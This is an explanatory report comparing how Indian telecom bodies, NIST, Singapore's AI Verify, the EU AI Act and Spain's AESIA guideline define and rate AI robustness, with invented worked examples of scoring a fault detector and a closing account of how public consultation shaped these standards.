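According to Sumability's *Government Drafting Norms to Evaluate AI Systems' Reliability and Recovery Time*, a news summary written before the draft, officials wanted to evaluate how AI systems in connected cars, drones, satellite internet and healthcare respond to failures and hacking. Under these early plans, companies might certify their own systems and publish ratings on measures such as the time taken to restore service after an outage. TEC would first report on the likely uses of AI in telecom and digital infrastructure, on metrics for robustness and on the government's role, and then consult industry.

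A rating for recovery time would mostly measure resilience, so a robustness rating would also need to cover how well a system works while conditions are abnormal.

An Indian telecom official said at a meeting in Geneva in May 2024 that TEC was developing a standard for assessing and rating robustness, according to FII News' *Verma led delegation to ITU’s WSIS+20 Forum*. The draft followed in November, with a title that limits it to telecom networks and digital infrastructure. This seems narrower than the early plans, although "digital infrastructure" could cover a lot.

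Nasscom told its members that TEC had "recently developed" a voluntary standard and attached the draft. Four days later, Suraksha P (2024) wrote in *MeitY, DoT at work on projects for fair AI development* that TEC "has proposed to develop" such standards. The second description is probably more accurate, since TEC could still change the draft.

These public accounts don't give the draft's definition of robustness, its stages, metrics or scoring steps, or who would carry out the assessment, so it would be unsafe to attribute a particular method to TEC. Self-certification and ratings for recovery time were early ideas that the draft may have dropped.

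It is also unclear whether TEC has finished the standard, as no final version had come to light by early December 2026. Without a final text, nobody can tell what the consultation changed. TEC moved faster on its fairness standard, issuing the draft on 29 December 2022 (Nasscom, 2023) and the final version within a year. The robustness draft is now two years old. A buyer who sees a product advertised with a "TEC robustness rating" should ask which text the assessor used.

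### How TEC rates fairness

The fairness standard, TEC 57050, is the best guide to how TEC might rate robustness. *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (2025) explains why a telecom body would write a fairness standard. In a future 6G network, biased AI could allocate resources unfairly or skew traffic routing by geography, device type or the make of a network component, so fairness here covers places and equipment as well as people.

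An assessment has three steps:

1. **Assess the risk.** The assessor works out where bias could enter the system and how much harm it could do.
2. **Choose metrics and thresholds.** The assessor decides how to measure bias in this system and how much is acceptable.
3. **Test the system.** The assessor calculates the metrics and compares them with the thresholds.

The scoring method has two levels. A bias index measures the bias connected with each protected attribute, a characteristic that should not affect how the system treats someone. A fairness score then summarises the whole system.

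Suppose an operator uses AI to decide which customers' faults to repair first, and the assessor is worried about customers in rural areas and customers with cheap phones. For each attribute, the assessor measures the gap between the two groups in the share who get a same-day repair, and the gap in the share of urgent faults that the system recognises as urgent. One way to combine the gaps is to take the square root of their average square, which gives large gaps extra weight:

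bias index = √[(gap₁² + gap₂²) / 2]

fairness score = 1 − √[(index₁² + index₂²) / 2]

A system with no gaps would score 1. These are the results for an invented system:

| Attribute | Gap in same-day repairs | Gap in urgent faults recognised | Bias index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural or urban | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Cheap or expensive phone | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The fairness score is high, at about 0.89, even though the system misses urgent faults 20 percentage points more often in one type of area than in the other. If the assessor had set a limit of 0.10 for each index in the second step, the system would fail on geography whatever its overall score. The score also depends on the list of attributes. Adding a third attribute with no gaps would raise it to 0.91 without helping rural customers.

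Much of this could apply to robustness. An assessor could start with the disturbances that would do the most harm and set the thresholds before seeing any results, as ISO/IEC's draft on statistical testing also requires. The assessor could then calculate an index for each disturbance and combine the indices into a score.

Other parts would be harder to apply to robustness. An assessor can usually list the protected attributes in advance, but not every disturbance that a network might encounter. Measuring robustness also takes more work, because the assessor has to run the system again under altered conditions, whereas bias can be measured by comparing groups within a single set of results. Someone trying to defeat a detector will look for a disturbance that is missing from the list, a problem with no close equivalent in fairness testing.

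According to *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*, TEC 57050 focuses on data in tables and on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. The detector in the packet core has no such answers, so engineers would have to supply them before applying the standard, for example by planting faults in old records.

### Later Indian documents

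India has since produced several other documents on AI in telecom and AI security. They deal more with failures, approvals and audits than with measuring robustness.

TEC's April 2026 notice lists TEC 57090:2025, a format for AI incident databases. Digital Watch's *AI Automation in Telecom* reports that TEC's Syed Tausif Abbas introduced it at the India AI Impact Summit 2026 as a voluntary standard for documenting AI incidents and learning from them. The notice could change its voluntary status.

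An incident database could improve robustness tests. If a quarter of the recorded failures began with a changed unit or setting, assessors would have a good reason to include such changes in every test. A common format would let them count these failures across operators, which is hard if one company files them under "software" and another under "human error".

The database would be much less useful for ranking systems. An operator with ten incidents might have fragile detectors, but it might also run a hundred detectors, or have engineers who report problems honestly. To calculate a failure rate, an assessor would also need to know how many systems each operator runs and for how long.

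**The telecom regulator's draft guidelines** go further. The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) issued them on 30 October 2026 and took comments until 27 November. TRAI's *What's New* lists the document as guidelines on the "responsible use" of AI, but it contains duties for companies that provide telecom services or run networks. EconoTimes' *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026) gives these as the main ones:

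- The company's board approves a policy that classifies each AI system as high, medium or low risk, and the company reviews the policy at least once every financial year.
- A designated officer approves each system before use.
- The company carries out validation, conformity and impact assessments before it deploys or modifies a system.
- The company records and investigates every AI incident and reports critical and high-severity ones to TRAI.

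The company remains accountable even if an outside supplier built the system. TRAI has not set a date for a final decision, and the deadlines for reporting incidents are still undecided, according to Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory*.

TRAI cites robustness as one of its reasons for acting, warning that shifts in a model's behaviour and deliberate attacks could make networks less resilient. The assessments before deployment are well suited to testing for both. The three risk classes depend on a system's importance to the network, its financial and operational effects and its effects on consumers. They do not measure robustness, so a high-risk system could still be very robust.

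TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, came closer to a robustness test in a September speech. He wanted companies to consider whether someone can quickly override a wrong decision and whether service continues when an AI function becomes unavailable, according to The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026). An operator could turn both into robustness claims by adding numbers. For example, it could require engineers to be able to reverse any automatic restart within two minutes and, when the detector is down, to find at least 20 of 50 planted faults using fixed limits.

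The final text's definitions of "modification" and "incident" could make a large difference to an operator. If retraining counts as a modification, an operator that retrains its detector every three months will need four assessments a year. If every false alert counts as an incident, the operator will have many to investigate, because its engineers accept that 30 to 40% of alerts may be wrong. It might then raise the alert limits to save work and miss more real faults.

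**CERT-In's audit guidelines** followed in early November. CERT-In, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team, is the government's cyber security agency, and its guidelines extend beyond telecom. Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026) reports that they call for companies to classify AI systems by risk, report security incidents within six hours, monitor systems continuously and keep logs for 180 days. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) reports that the framework has four risk tiers and that the requirements for high-risk and critical systems apply in full to small firms and startups, but that the document doesn't specify its legal basis, when it applies or what happens to organisations that ignore it.

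A security audit concerns robustness mainly where an attacker could alter a system's data or inputs, so it might miss an ordinary breakdown such as a stalled collection server. Continuous monitoring is more widely useful because the same records can reveal both tampering and drift. The 180-day period is rather short for drift, though, since an operator that wanted to compare this year's festival traffic with last year's would have to keep its records for longer.

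An operator could classify the same detector twice, in one of three classes for TRAI and one of four tiers for CERT-In, and the results might not match. A detector on an isolated network might be of little concern to a security auditor but very important to the telecom regulator if engineers depend on it. Neither classification would show how many faults the detector finds when counters are missing.

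### NIST's framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework applies to AI in any industry. Version 1.0 dates from January 2023, and NIST has since added a supplement on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The framework has four functions:

- **Govern:** the organisation sets policies and decides who is responsible.
- **Map:** it describes the system, its purpose and the people it could affect.
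- **Measure:** it assesses the risks with tests and other evidence.
- **Manage:** it decides which risks to reduce or accept, and acts on those decisions.

NIST divides these functions into 72 outcomes. Robustness falls mainly under the outcome that a system should be valid and reliable, and has no category of its own. Under that outcome, the organisation also documents how far the results apply beyond the conditions in which it developed the system. Other outcomes cover security and resilience, monitoring in use and the ability to switch off a system that does not work as intended.

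An outcome describes what an organisation should achieve and leaves the method open. NIST doesn't specify how many counters should go missing in a test or how many faults a detector should still find, and it lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. A hospital and a mobile operator can therefore use the same framework, but two operators could follow it equally carefully and reach opposite decisions about the same detector. A buyer also can't conclude from "we follow the NIST framework" that a product passed any particular test.

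The closest thing to a grade is a profile, in which an organisation can describe the outcomes it achieves now and the ones it wants to achieve, so that it can work on the gaps. Profiles are useful within one organisation, but two suppliers' profiles are hard to compare because each supplier chooses its own targets.

The framework does have one advantage over a score, because organisations are supposed to document the risks they cannot or will not measure. If nobody has tested a detector against deliberate tampering, the record should include that fact, whereas a score calculated from the completed tests would leave tampering out.

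Specific tests may come from elsewhere at NIST, which has outlined a separate standard on testing and evaluating AI. The US Chamber of Commerce commented on the outline in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV* (Richards, 2025).

### Singapore's AI Verify

AI Verify consists of a testing framework and free software. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched it as a pilot in 2022 and released the software's code in 2023. A company can run the tests on its own computers, so it doesn't have to hand its model or data to anyone else.

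The framework has 11 principles, including robustness, fairness, security and human oversight. The original software tests three of them: robustness, fairness and explainability (how well people can understand the reasons for an output). The company also completes process checks for all 11, answering yes, no or not applicable to each check and adding evidence or an explanation. The robustness checks cover topics such as data quality, the risk of attack and which changes should lead to a new review.

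For images, the software applies corruptions such as blur and noise and measures how accuracy changes. For data in tables, it can search for small changes that alter the model's answer. The search starts from a heavily altered input that the model gets wrong, then moves step by step back towards the original while the answer stays wrong. If it ends very close to the original, a tiny change is enough to cause an error. The search needs only the model's outputs, so an assessor with black-box access could run it.

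Each part can catch some problems that the other misses. The software can show that a model fails on slightly noisy data even when every process check has been answered "yes", and the process checks can show that there is no plan for failures.

The resulting report has no overall grade or pass mark. Singapore's authorities don't set a threshold, so the buyer has to decide whether a fall from 90% to 80% is acceptable. A company can also assess itself.

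The original software is also limited to models that sort inputs into categories or predict a number, and it works mainly with tables and images. Singapore has since extended the framework to generative AI and released a separate tool, Project Moonshot, for testing language models. The detector in the packet core forecasts numbers, but its main task is to find unusual patterns over time, so engineers would have to adapt the tests or write their own.

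### Three reports on one fault detector

Suppose the operator plants 50 faults in old records and runs the detector on them under four conditions. All these results are invented:

| Condition | Faults found | Loss compared with ordinary conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 of 50 | – |
| Ten counters empty | 40 of 50 | 0.10 |
| Traffic doubled | 43 of 50 | 0.04 |
| Several counters in the wrong unit | 27 of 50 | 0.36 |

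The operator also finds that the detector takes 18 minutes to recover from a stalled server. Engineers can override the detector's alerts, but nobody has written a plan for working without it.

**A rating modelled on TEC's fairness standard** would turn the losses into a score. With the same calculation as in the repair example, the result is

1 − √[(0.10² + 0.04² + 0.36²) / 3] ≈ 0.78.

The score would have been 0.92 if the assessor had left out the test with the wrong unit. If the detector were allowed to lose at most 0.20 under each disturbance, it would fail that test despite its reasonable score. The 18-minute recovery and the missing plan would not affect this calculation.

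**Under NIST's framework**, the operator would record its reasoning, perhaps like this: "The detector advises engineers and takes no action itself. We accept a result of at least 40 out of 50. The detector achieves this when ten counters are empty and when traffic doubles, but not when a unit is wrong. We will add an automatic unit check before launch and repeat the test. We have not tested deliberate tampering. The head of network operations accepts this risk until March."

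Another operator, whose software restarts cells whenever the detector raises an alert, might postpone the launch based on the same results, and both operators would have followed the framework.

An AI Verify report would show the detector's accuracy before and after the software altered its inputs, if engineers had adapted the detector to work with the software. The standard tests would probably miss the problem with units, because they make small changes to the inputs, while a changed unit can make a reading several times too large. Engineers could add the operator's three conditions as a separate test. In the process checks, the operator would answer yes to being able to override alerts and no to having a plan for outages, and would explain each answer.

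| | Rating modelled on TEC's fairness standard | NIST framework | AI Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 0.78 out of 1 | A decision, with reasons and someone responsible | Test results and completed checks |
| Wrong unit | Lowers the score | Leads to a new check before launch | Appears only if engineers add the test |
| No plan for outages | Not in the score | A gap for the operator to close | A "no" in the process checks |
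| Who sets the threshold | The assessor, before testing | The operator | The reader of the report |
| Ease of comparing two products | High, if both had the same tests | Low | Moderate, if both suppliers used similar data |

The operator can run the tests once and use the results for all three. In 2023, American and Singaporean officials published a joint mapping between the NIST framework and AI Verify, which makes it easier to see where the same evidence fits. If TRAI adopts its draft, the operator's designated officer could also use this evidence when deciding whether to approve the detector.

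An operator choosing between two suppliers would learn more by running its own comparison than by reading documents the suppliers prepared using different data. It could send both suppliers the same month of records, with the same 50 faults planted in them, without telling them where the faults are.

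## The European Union's legal requirement and its technical standard

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust but gives no tests or pass marks. Europe's standards bodies must supply the technical detail, and they have not finished doing so.

### Article 15

The first paragraph requires an appropriate level of robustness throughout a system's life. The provider (the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name) must determine what level is appropriate from the system's purpose and risks. If a credit scoring model becomes unreliable after launch because the economy shifts, the provider may be in breach even though nobody has altered the software.

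Under paragraph 2, the European Commission must work with organisations such as metrology authorities, which specialise in measurement, to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. This implies that agreed methods were missing when the law passed.

Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. It does not mention robustness, but Article 13, on transparency, requires the instructions to state the level of robustness that the provider has tested. A buyer should therefore receive some information about robustness, though two providers could measure it in different ways.

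Paragraph 4 contains most of the detail on robustness. It requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those that come from interaction with people or other systems. "Resilient" here seems to cover withstanding a fault as well as recovering from it. The provider must take both technical and organisational measures, so staff training could count alongside better software. Redundancy, such as a backup or fail-safe plan, is one permitted way to achieve robustness, but it isn't required. The rule is firmer for systems that keep learning, whose developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and deal with any feedback loops that remain.

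Paragraph 5 sets a separate cybersecurity duty. Systems must resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, and the measures must cover poisoned training data and adversarial examples where appropriate. ISO/IEC's quality model treats adversarial inputs as a matter of robustness, so a provider that tests robustness in the engineer's sense could cover parts of both the robustness and cybersecurity duties. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) tries to connect the legal terms with machine-learning research.

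Article 15 doesn't list the disturbances a system must withstand or set a limit on how much performance it may lose. Its requirement that systems be "as resilient as possible" is hard to apply literally, because a provider could nearly always add another backup server. The article also doesn't set grades of robustness. If keeping 80% of ordinary accuracy is appropriate for some use, systems that keep 81% and 99% both comply and carry the same CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU law. The Act's risk categories don't rank systems by robustness either, because those categories reflect the harm a system could do.

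### The missing standard

A harmonised standard can turn this general duty into specific requirements. The Commission requests the standard, and European standards bodies write it. The Commission then checks the text against the Act and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal, according to its *General FAQ*. A provider that follows a listed standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence to the contrary. Providers can use other methods but must justify them.

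CEN and CENELEC accepted the Commission's request in May 2023 but missed the deadline of 30 April 2025. In October 2025 they adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up the work, as their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced.

The robustness standard also has a new number. The committee divided its planned single framework for trustworthy AI into parts, and Part 2, prEN 18229-2, is now "Accuracy and robustness" ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes the draft, as of February, as covering terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on accuracy and robustness. The working group had reviewed the last objections in January and was about to send its final version to the Commission, before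 the enquiry in which national bodies comment and vote.

The committee then divided the framework again. By July, Luxembourg's official list, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), gave Part 2 the title "Transparency" and had no part on accuracy or robustness. DIN, the German standards body, opened projects for accuracy and robustness on 4 August, and its *AI trustworthiness framework* lists robustness as Part 5, prEN 18229-5. In November, DIN's page for Part 2 still had the old title, but its summary mentioned only transparency, and DIN listed a draft for January 2027. Anyone who orders prEN 18229-2 for its robustness tests may therefore get a document about transparency.

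The tests and thresholds in Part 5 are unknown, because no draft or scope for it had been found by early December 2026. No explanation of the split had been found either. The best clue is the new Part 4, on accuracy, which StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes as "not specific to any particular sector". Part 5 will probably not be sector-specific either.

The cybersecurity standard is further along. It reached the enquiry stage in May 2026, with publication expected in January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. Providers could therefore have European criteria for adversarial examples well before they have any for sensor failures.

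### Deadlines and assessment routes

An amendment to the Act, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

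The first date leaves little time. The enquiry on the committee's quality management standard closed at the end of January 2026, and Luxembourg listed the standard as published by July. If the same steps took six months for the robustness standard, its enquiry would have to close by the end of May 2027 for publication just before the deadline, and the Commission would still have to review it.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider needs a conformity assessment. The route depends on the type of system:

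| System | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Most uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric uses in Annex III, such as face recognition | The provider or a notified body if the provider followed harmonised standards in full; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under existing safety laws, such as many medical devices | Generally a notified body, as part of the product's usual assessment | 2 August 2028 |

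A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess AI systems. The missing standard most directly affects face recognition, because without harmonised standards a provider cannot choose to assess its own system.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning, the Act exempts changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment. For example, the supplier of a lender's scoring model could specify that the model will retrain every month and may change its weights within set limits. If retraining took the model outside those limits, it might need a new assessment.

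### AESIA's guideline

Until the standard is published, providers can use the non-binding robustness guideline from Spain's supervisory agency, AESIA. The guideline came from a pilot in Spain in which companies tried out the Act's requirements. AESIA revised it in December 2025, so it predates the new deadlines and still names prEN 18229-2 as the future basis for assessing robustness.

The guideline has six steps:

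1. Set the robustness requirements and choose metrics for them.
2. Plan experiments, using statistics, proofs, practical trials or a combination.
3. Run the experiments and record the data and results.
4. Compare the results with the chosen metrics.
5. Interpret them together, including how they change over time.
6. Decide whether the system is robust enough, and if it isn't, return to the step that can correct the problem.

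This is much the same cycle as in Part 1 of the ISO/IEC series, and it also allows the metrics to be changed until the system passes.

One of AESIA's examples is a system that helps police detect false crime reports. The provider selects equal numbers of true and false reports, randomly changes 5% of the words in each, and checks how the system's answers change. The test is easy to run and would expose a system that relies on a few keywords. But random replacements don't resemble the differences in wording when another officer writes down the same story, so the provider would also need a test with realistic rewording.

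AESIA suggests different metrics for different tasks:

| Task | Some of the suggested metrics |
|---|---|
| Choosing between two categories | Balanced accuracy, precision-recall curve |
| Choosing among several categories | Cohen's kappa, Matthews correlation coefficient |
| Giving scores | Area under the curve, lift |
| Predicting a number | Typical error, largest error |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases that the system gets right. The detector that always reports "no fault" would score 50%. Lift compares the cases a model picks out with a random selection. If 12% of the borrowers with the worst scores default, compared with 4% of all borrowers, the lift is 3.

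These are mostly ordinary accuracy measures, so a tester has to calculate them under normal and altered conditions. AESIA doesn't set thresholds, so the provider has to choose and document its own minimum values.

For errors and faults, the guideline recommends alerts to the people responsible and an automatic shutdown if nobody responds within a safe time. In another example, a system that ranks employees for promotion lacks some people's records. It lists everyone it has less information about than average so that staff can fill the gaps, and produces a second ranking using missing values estimated from colleagues with complete records. The list is probably the safer remedy, since an estimate could give an unusual employee the score of a typical one.

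Under the advice on backups, a provider should keep automatic copies of data, models and logs, ideally on a second device or service. It should also design components to fail safely and have tools for recovery and for tracing changes in the data. The police system runs in data centres at several locations and adds capacity when demand rises. Before each update, software runs a set of tests and checks accuracy. These measures protect against a power cut or a bad update but, like any set of identical copies, they don't protect against a wrong answer from the model.

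AESIA's advice on continued learning covers any system that engineers retrain, as well as those that learn automatically. It asks providers to watch for data drift, concept drift and models too simple for their task. It also asks them to check for catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data makes a model lose what it learned before.

In the police example, officers record the correct answer whenever they find the system was wrong, and the provider adds anonymised copies to the training data for later updates. This helps with drift but could leave a feedback loop in place. If the system labels a true report as false and the police drop the case, nobody may discover the mistake. An independent review of a random sample of reports would catch some of these mistakes, including ones where officers had agreed with the system.

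AESIA also expects the organisations that use a system to train staff to notice declining performance, follow the monitoring results and tell the provider about errors. The guideline is a good checklist for all this, but its section on certification oddly refers to two software licences, which set terms for using a system and can't show that the system is robust.

### The argument of "Lost in Vagueness"

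AESIA leaves many choices to the provider, and the general European standard may do the same. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that a general standard can't do much better on its own. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Robustness concerns a particular kind of performance and particular disturbances.
2. The use case, the data and the model determine which of these matter.
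3. They therefore also determine which tests, metrics and thresholds are suitable.
4. A standard for all sectors can't specify these for every combination.
5. A general standard alone therefore leaves providers with too many arbitrary choices.

The first premise is sound, and a robustness claim can't be tested without it. Tamponi and colleagues call the two parts "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". For example, a video filter for children should above all let no harmful videos through, even if it blocks some harmless ones. A shop might prefer a theft detector that raises false alarms to one that misses thieves. The same loss of overall accuracy could be acceptable in one system but not in the other.

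The second premise is largely right about use cases and data. A self-driving car may face attackers, while a model that forecasts an epidemic probably won't. Images can be blurred, and text can contain typing errors. But some disturbances, such as missing values, stale data and changed units, affect almost every system, and a general standard could require tests for them. The model seems less important here. Its design affects how well a system handles blur and which proofs are practical, but not how blurred a hospital's images are.

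The evidence for the third premise is a comparison of two studies of medical image classifiers. In one, researchers tested a classifier that looks for kidney cancer in tissue images against six kinds of adversarial attack. In the other, researchers trained a model to look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, using images from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and tested it on American ones. Both classifiers are neural networks that detect disease in images, yet the robustness tests had little in common.

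Researchers chose different tests, but this does not show that the systems needed different ones. Researchers also trained the kidney classifier on one collection of images and tested it on another, from Aachen, so a change of hospital mattered there too. Someone could also attack the X-ray classifier. A hospital might reasonably want both kinds of test for both systems, with different thresholds.

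The fourth premise is true if a standard has to list every test. But a standard could instead require providers to document the expected disturbances, explain their choice of tests and fix thresholds in advance, as the ISO/IEC draft on statistical testing does for neural networks. That would rule out many arbitrary choices without specifying disturbances such as types of blur. It wouldn't stop a provider from listing only a few easy disturbances, which is Tamponi and colleagues' strongest point. The Commission's request also supports their argument, because it calls for at least a range of technical options and guidance on applying them.

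Their alternative keeps the general standard for shared terms and principles and adds more specific layers:

- Standards for each field would list its likely disturbances, their causes and possible remedies at each point in a system's life.
- The European standards bodies would run an online repository of recommended tests, metrics and benchmarks, to which providers could add new methods and experiences.
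- The repository would also cover regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under an authority's supervision.

The repository could keep up with new attacks much faster than a standard, which takes years to revise. It would need careful editing, though, because providers would have a reason to recommend tests their own products pass. Its legal effect would also be limited, since Tamponi and colleagues treat providers' contributions as information only, and a new test would gain a presumption of conformity only through a standard listed in the Official Journal.

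### The case for one general standard

A general standard covers systems that no specialist committee has considered. Annex III has eight broad areas, so even three specialised standards for each would make 24, not counting those for medical devices and other products. The committee has already missed its deadline for a much shorter list of standards. Companies that sell similar software in several fields would also face higher costs if they had to follow a different standard in each.

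A general standard would improve legal certainty in some ways. Providers and authorities would work from the same text, with no dispute over whether a system that assesses both loan and job applicants belongs under finance or employment. But if the requirements are vague, a provider could follow every step and still not know whether a loss of 5 percentage points was acceptable.

Two invented cases show what each approach would add.

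A medical imaging system scores chest X-rays from 0 to 100 and refers patients with 50 or more to a doctor. At the hospital where engineers developed it, 90 of 100 patients with tuberculosis score at least 50. A new hospital's scanner produces slightly different images, which lower every score by 10 points. If 20 of the 90 originally scored between 50 and 59, the system now refers only 70 of the 100.

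The area under the curve doesn't change, because the system still ranks the patients in the same order. It is one of the measures AESIA suggests for scoring systems, and both studies in *Lost in Vagueness* used it to measure robustness. A provider that reported only this figure could claim perfect robustness even if the system missed three times as many sick patients.

A general standard could prevent this by requiring tests at the threshold that doctors will use. It could also require data from new sites. A standard for medical imaging could go further and name the differences to test, such as scanner model, patient size and radiation dose, and set the largest acceptable rise in missed cases. Experts would have to agree on those values, but they could do it once for many products.

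**A credit scoring system** needs almost none of the same tests. For example, a lender's default rate might be 4% in a normal year, and 12% among the tenth of borrowers with the worst scores. In a recession, both rates double, to 8% and 24%. The system's estimated default rates are now half what they should be, so the lender approves loans that many people can't repay. Neither of AESIA's suggested metrics would reveal this, because the lift (the second rate divided by the first) is still 3 and the area under the curve hardly changes.

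A general standard that required tests under "foreseeable changes in conditions" would cover a recession only if the provider thought to include one. A standard for lending could require a test on records from an earlier downturn. It could also address a feedback loop specific to lending. A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so if its model wrongly refuses seasonal workers, the lender never gets the evidence that those refusals were mistakes. The lender could approve a small random sample of applicants whom the model would refuse. If 190 of 200 repaid, the model would probably be too strict.

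Both cases need the same general procedure and a short list of compulsory tests for the field. The list is arguably more important for credit scoring, because the provider assesses its own system and no notified body will check whether it tested for a recession. A general standard with short annexes for the most common uses would provide both and cost much less than dozens of separate standards.

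The scope of the original European framework included a method for adapting general requirements to particular fields and applications, according to Mavroyiannos and colleagues. The published scope of Part 4 doesn't mention such a method, and it is unclear whether Part 5 will include one.

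## How public consultation shapes the criteria

Most standards bodies ask for comments before they finalize their short lists of compulsory tests. The people who reply often work for companies whose products the standard will cover.

A small change to a standard's wording can decide whether a product passes. Suppose a draft standard fails any detector whose share of planted faults found drops by more than 0.20 under any listed disturbance. The share fell by 0.36 for the detector in the earlier comparison when several counters arrived in the wrong unit, so that detector would fail. Its supplier could comment that 0.40 is a more realistic limit, or that wrong units are the operator's mistake and don't belong on the list. If the drafters accepted either comment, the detector would pass. An operator's engineer could point out that the list leaves out stalled servers. If the drafters added them,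 every detector would face one more test.

### From first questions to final text

A full consultation has five steps:

1. The standards body asks what the standard should cover.
2. Officials or a committee of experts write a draft.
3. The body publishes or circulates the draft and sets a deadline for comments.
4. The drafters accept, adapt or reject each comment.
5. An official or a vote approves the final text.

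The main bodies divide this work differently:

| | TEC | ISO/IEC | CEN and CENELEC | NIST "zero drafts" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the work | TEC, with public questions | Member countries, by approving a proposal | For the AI Act, the European Commission | NIST, with an outline |
| Who writes the draft | TEC | A working group of experts | A working group of experts | NIST |
| How outsiders comment | Directly | Through a national body | Mostly through a national body | Directly |
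| Who approves the standard | TEC | National bodies, by vote | National bodies, by vote | Whichever standards organisation takes up the draft |

TEC controls every step, so commenters can persuade it but can't block a text. Indian authorities also tend to set short deadlines for comments. TEC allowed two weeks for its first questions on fairness, and TRAI allowed four for its recent draft on AI in telecom, according to IANS's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026). Draft rules from the Department of Telecommunications (DoT, 2025) would require at least 30 days for telecom standards and oblige the authority to consider comments. They would also let it issue a standard provisionally despite that requirement.

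ISO and IEC gather opinions on draft standards through their member countries. The Bureau of Indian Standards explains that experts write the first working draft once a majority of member countries has approved the project. Later drafts go to every member, and each country forms its opinion in a national "mirror committee". The Greek standards body posted the full draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, the standard on statistical methods for neural networks, but according to the foreword, readers should send feedback to their own national body. An Indian engineer who wanted a stricter rule on thresholds would therefore have to convince India's committee before anyone abroad considered the idea.

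National bodies then vote on the draft in what ISO calls the enquiry stage. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If participating members cast the only votes, with 21 in favour and 9 against, the draft would meet the first condition (70% in favour) but fail the second (30% against). ISO/IEC's public entry for 24029-3 shows that voting has closed but doesn't include the result or the comments.

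European committees answer comments in writing. According to ETUC, the editor of the draft on accuracy and robustness circulated a revised text in December 2025 with a response to each comment. Members who disagreed had until 27 January to ask for reconsideration, and the working group reviewed their requests on two days that week.

The public enquiry that follows can stop a text. The committee's quality management standard failed in January 2026 because too few countries voted for it and those countries had too small a share of the population. The enquiry drew 1,288 comments. The editor proposed how to resolve them, and the working group scheduled a five-day meeting in London for requests to reconsider. The standard was still published by July. National bodies that voted against the draft had far more influence than anyone who writes to TEC, but the public can't easily see how they used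 it because confidentiality rules cover current projects.

NIST prepares a zero draft with public comments and then offers it to a standards organisation as a starting point. Commenters can influence the draft before any committee has become attached to its own wording. But the organisation that takes it up can change any part of it, so a comment that NIST accepts may not be reflected in the standard.

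### How TEC wrote its fairness standard

TEC's fairness standard, TEC 57050, is the only Indian AI rating whose drafting can be followed from the first questions to a final text. Its central idea predates the consultation. On 19 January 2022, *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* (Agarwal and Agarwal, 2022) proposed a fairness score for AI systems and a procedure for third-party auditors to issue certificates. Avinash Agarwal, who co-wrote the paper, was also the TEC official to whom companies addressed their comments.

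TEC opened its consultation five weeks later, on 22 February, with a deadline of 8 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Framework for Fairness Assessment of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems*. Business Standard's *TEC seeks inputs for norms to address social, legal issues in AI* reports that TEC planned a voluntary scheme and wanted suggestions for procedures to suit different types of AI. The questions covered how to classify systems, the types of bias, the metrics industry used, and how to handle code and training data.

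Nasscom (2022) answered them but objected to the whole project, arguing that people define fairness in different ways and that the concept was not yet clear enough for even a voluntary standard. BSA, an association of software companies whose members include Microsoft and IBM, includes its first reply in *The Telecom Engineering Centre's Draft Standard on Fairness Assessment and Rating* (2023). In that reply, BSA asked TEC to concentrate on high-risk systems and to give advice on choosing metrics instead of endorsing particular ones. The reply is dated 25 March, 17 days after the deadline, so either TEC had extended the deadline or the reply was late.

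TEC included a scoring method in its draft of 29 December 2022 despite both objections. In January 2023, BSA complained again that the scoring and testing were too prescriptive. Nasscom changed its position and praised the approach, but asked for nine changes. TEC published the final standard later that year, and OpenGov Asia describes it as drawing on "comprehensive stakeholder consultations".

The table compares Nasscom's requests with two accounts of the final standard, *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* and the framework by Agarwal and Nene. People from TEC helped write both accounts, which summarise the standard without reproducing its wording, so a small edit to the standard would not show up in them.

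| Request in February 2023 | What the accounts describe | Met? |
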